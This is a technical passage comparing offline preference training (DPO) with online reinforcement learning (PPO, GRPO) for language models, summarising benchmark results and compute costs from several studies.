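GRPO and DPO use the same differences, but DPO usually takes them from a fixed dataset (offline training), while GRPO draws new responses from the current model (online training). *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) was an early comparison of DPO with PPO, using Tülu 2 13B and five preference datasets. The researchers trained one copy of the model with DPO on the pairs. For PPO, they used the same pairs to train a reward model, which then scored new responses to the same prompts.

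PPO's average lead was 0.7 points over all tests, 1.3 on reasoning (GSM8K and BIG-Bench Hard) and 2.9 on coding. The reasoning lead comes mostly from one dataset, Nectar, where PPO was 5.4 points ahead, compared with an average of 0.3 points on the other four. PPO also made the models much more likely to reason step by step on mathematics problems, which may account for part of the gain. Most of the data were chat comparisons and the judge was a learned model, so the study provides little evidence about training with a verifier.

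*DeepSeekMath* tests fresh responses more cleanly, though it doesn't test pairs. It trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model to imitate its own correct responses, sampled either from the initial model or from the current one. The two versions did about equally well at first, but the version trained on fresh responses was clearly better later. This makes sense, because the initial model's responses become less like the current model's as training proceeds.

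The more recent *Surgical Post-Training* found that offline BCO followed by GRPO beat either method alone on AIME 2024, which suggests that the two kinds of training can complement each other.

Published recipes differ on whether to include an offline preference stage. DAPO goes straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. *Surgical Post-Training* (2026) includes an offline stage that applies an unpaired loss to paired data, and Lee and colleagues (2026) ran DPO on a model that could already reason well. The main attraction of an offline stage is that it takes little compute once the pairs exist. Training on the 4,000 corrected pairs took 16 minutes on eight processors. The runs with groups of two took two to seven hours, though on different models.
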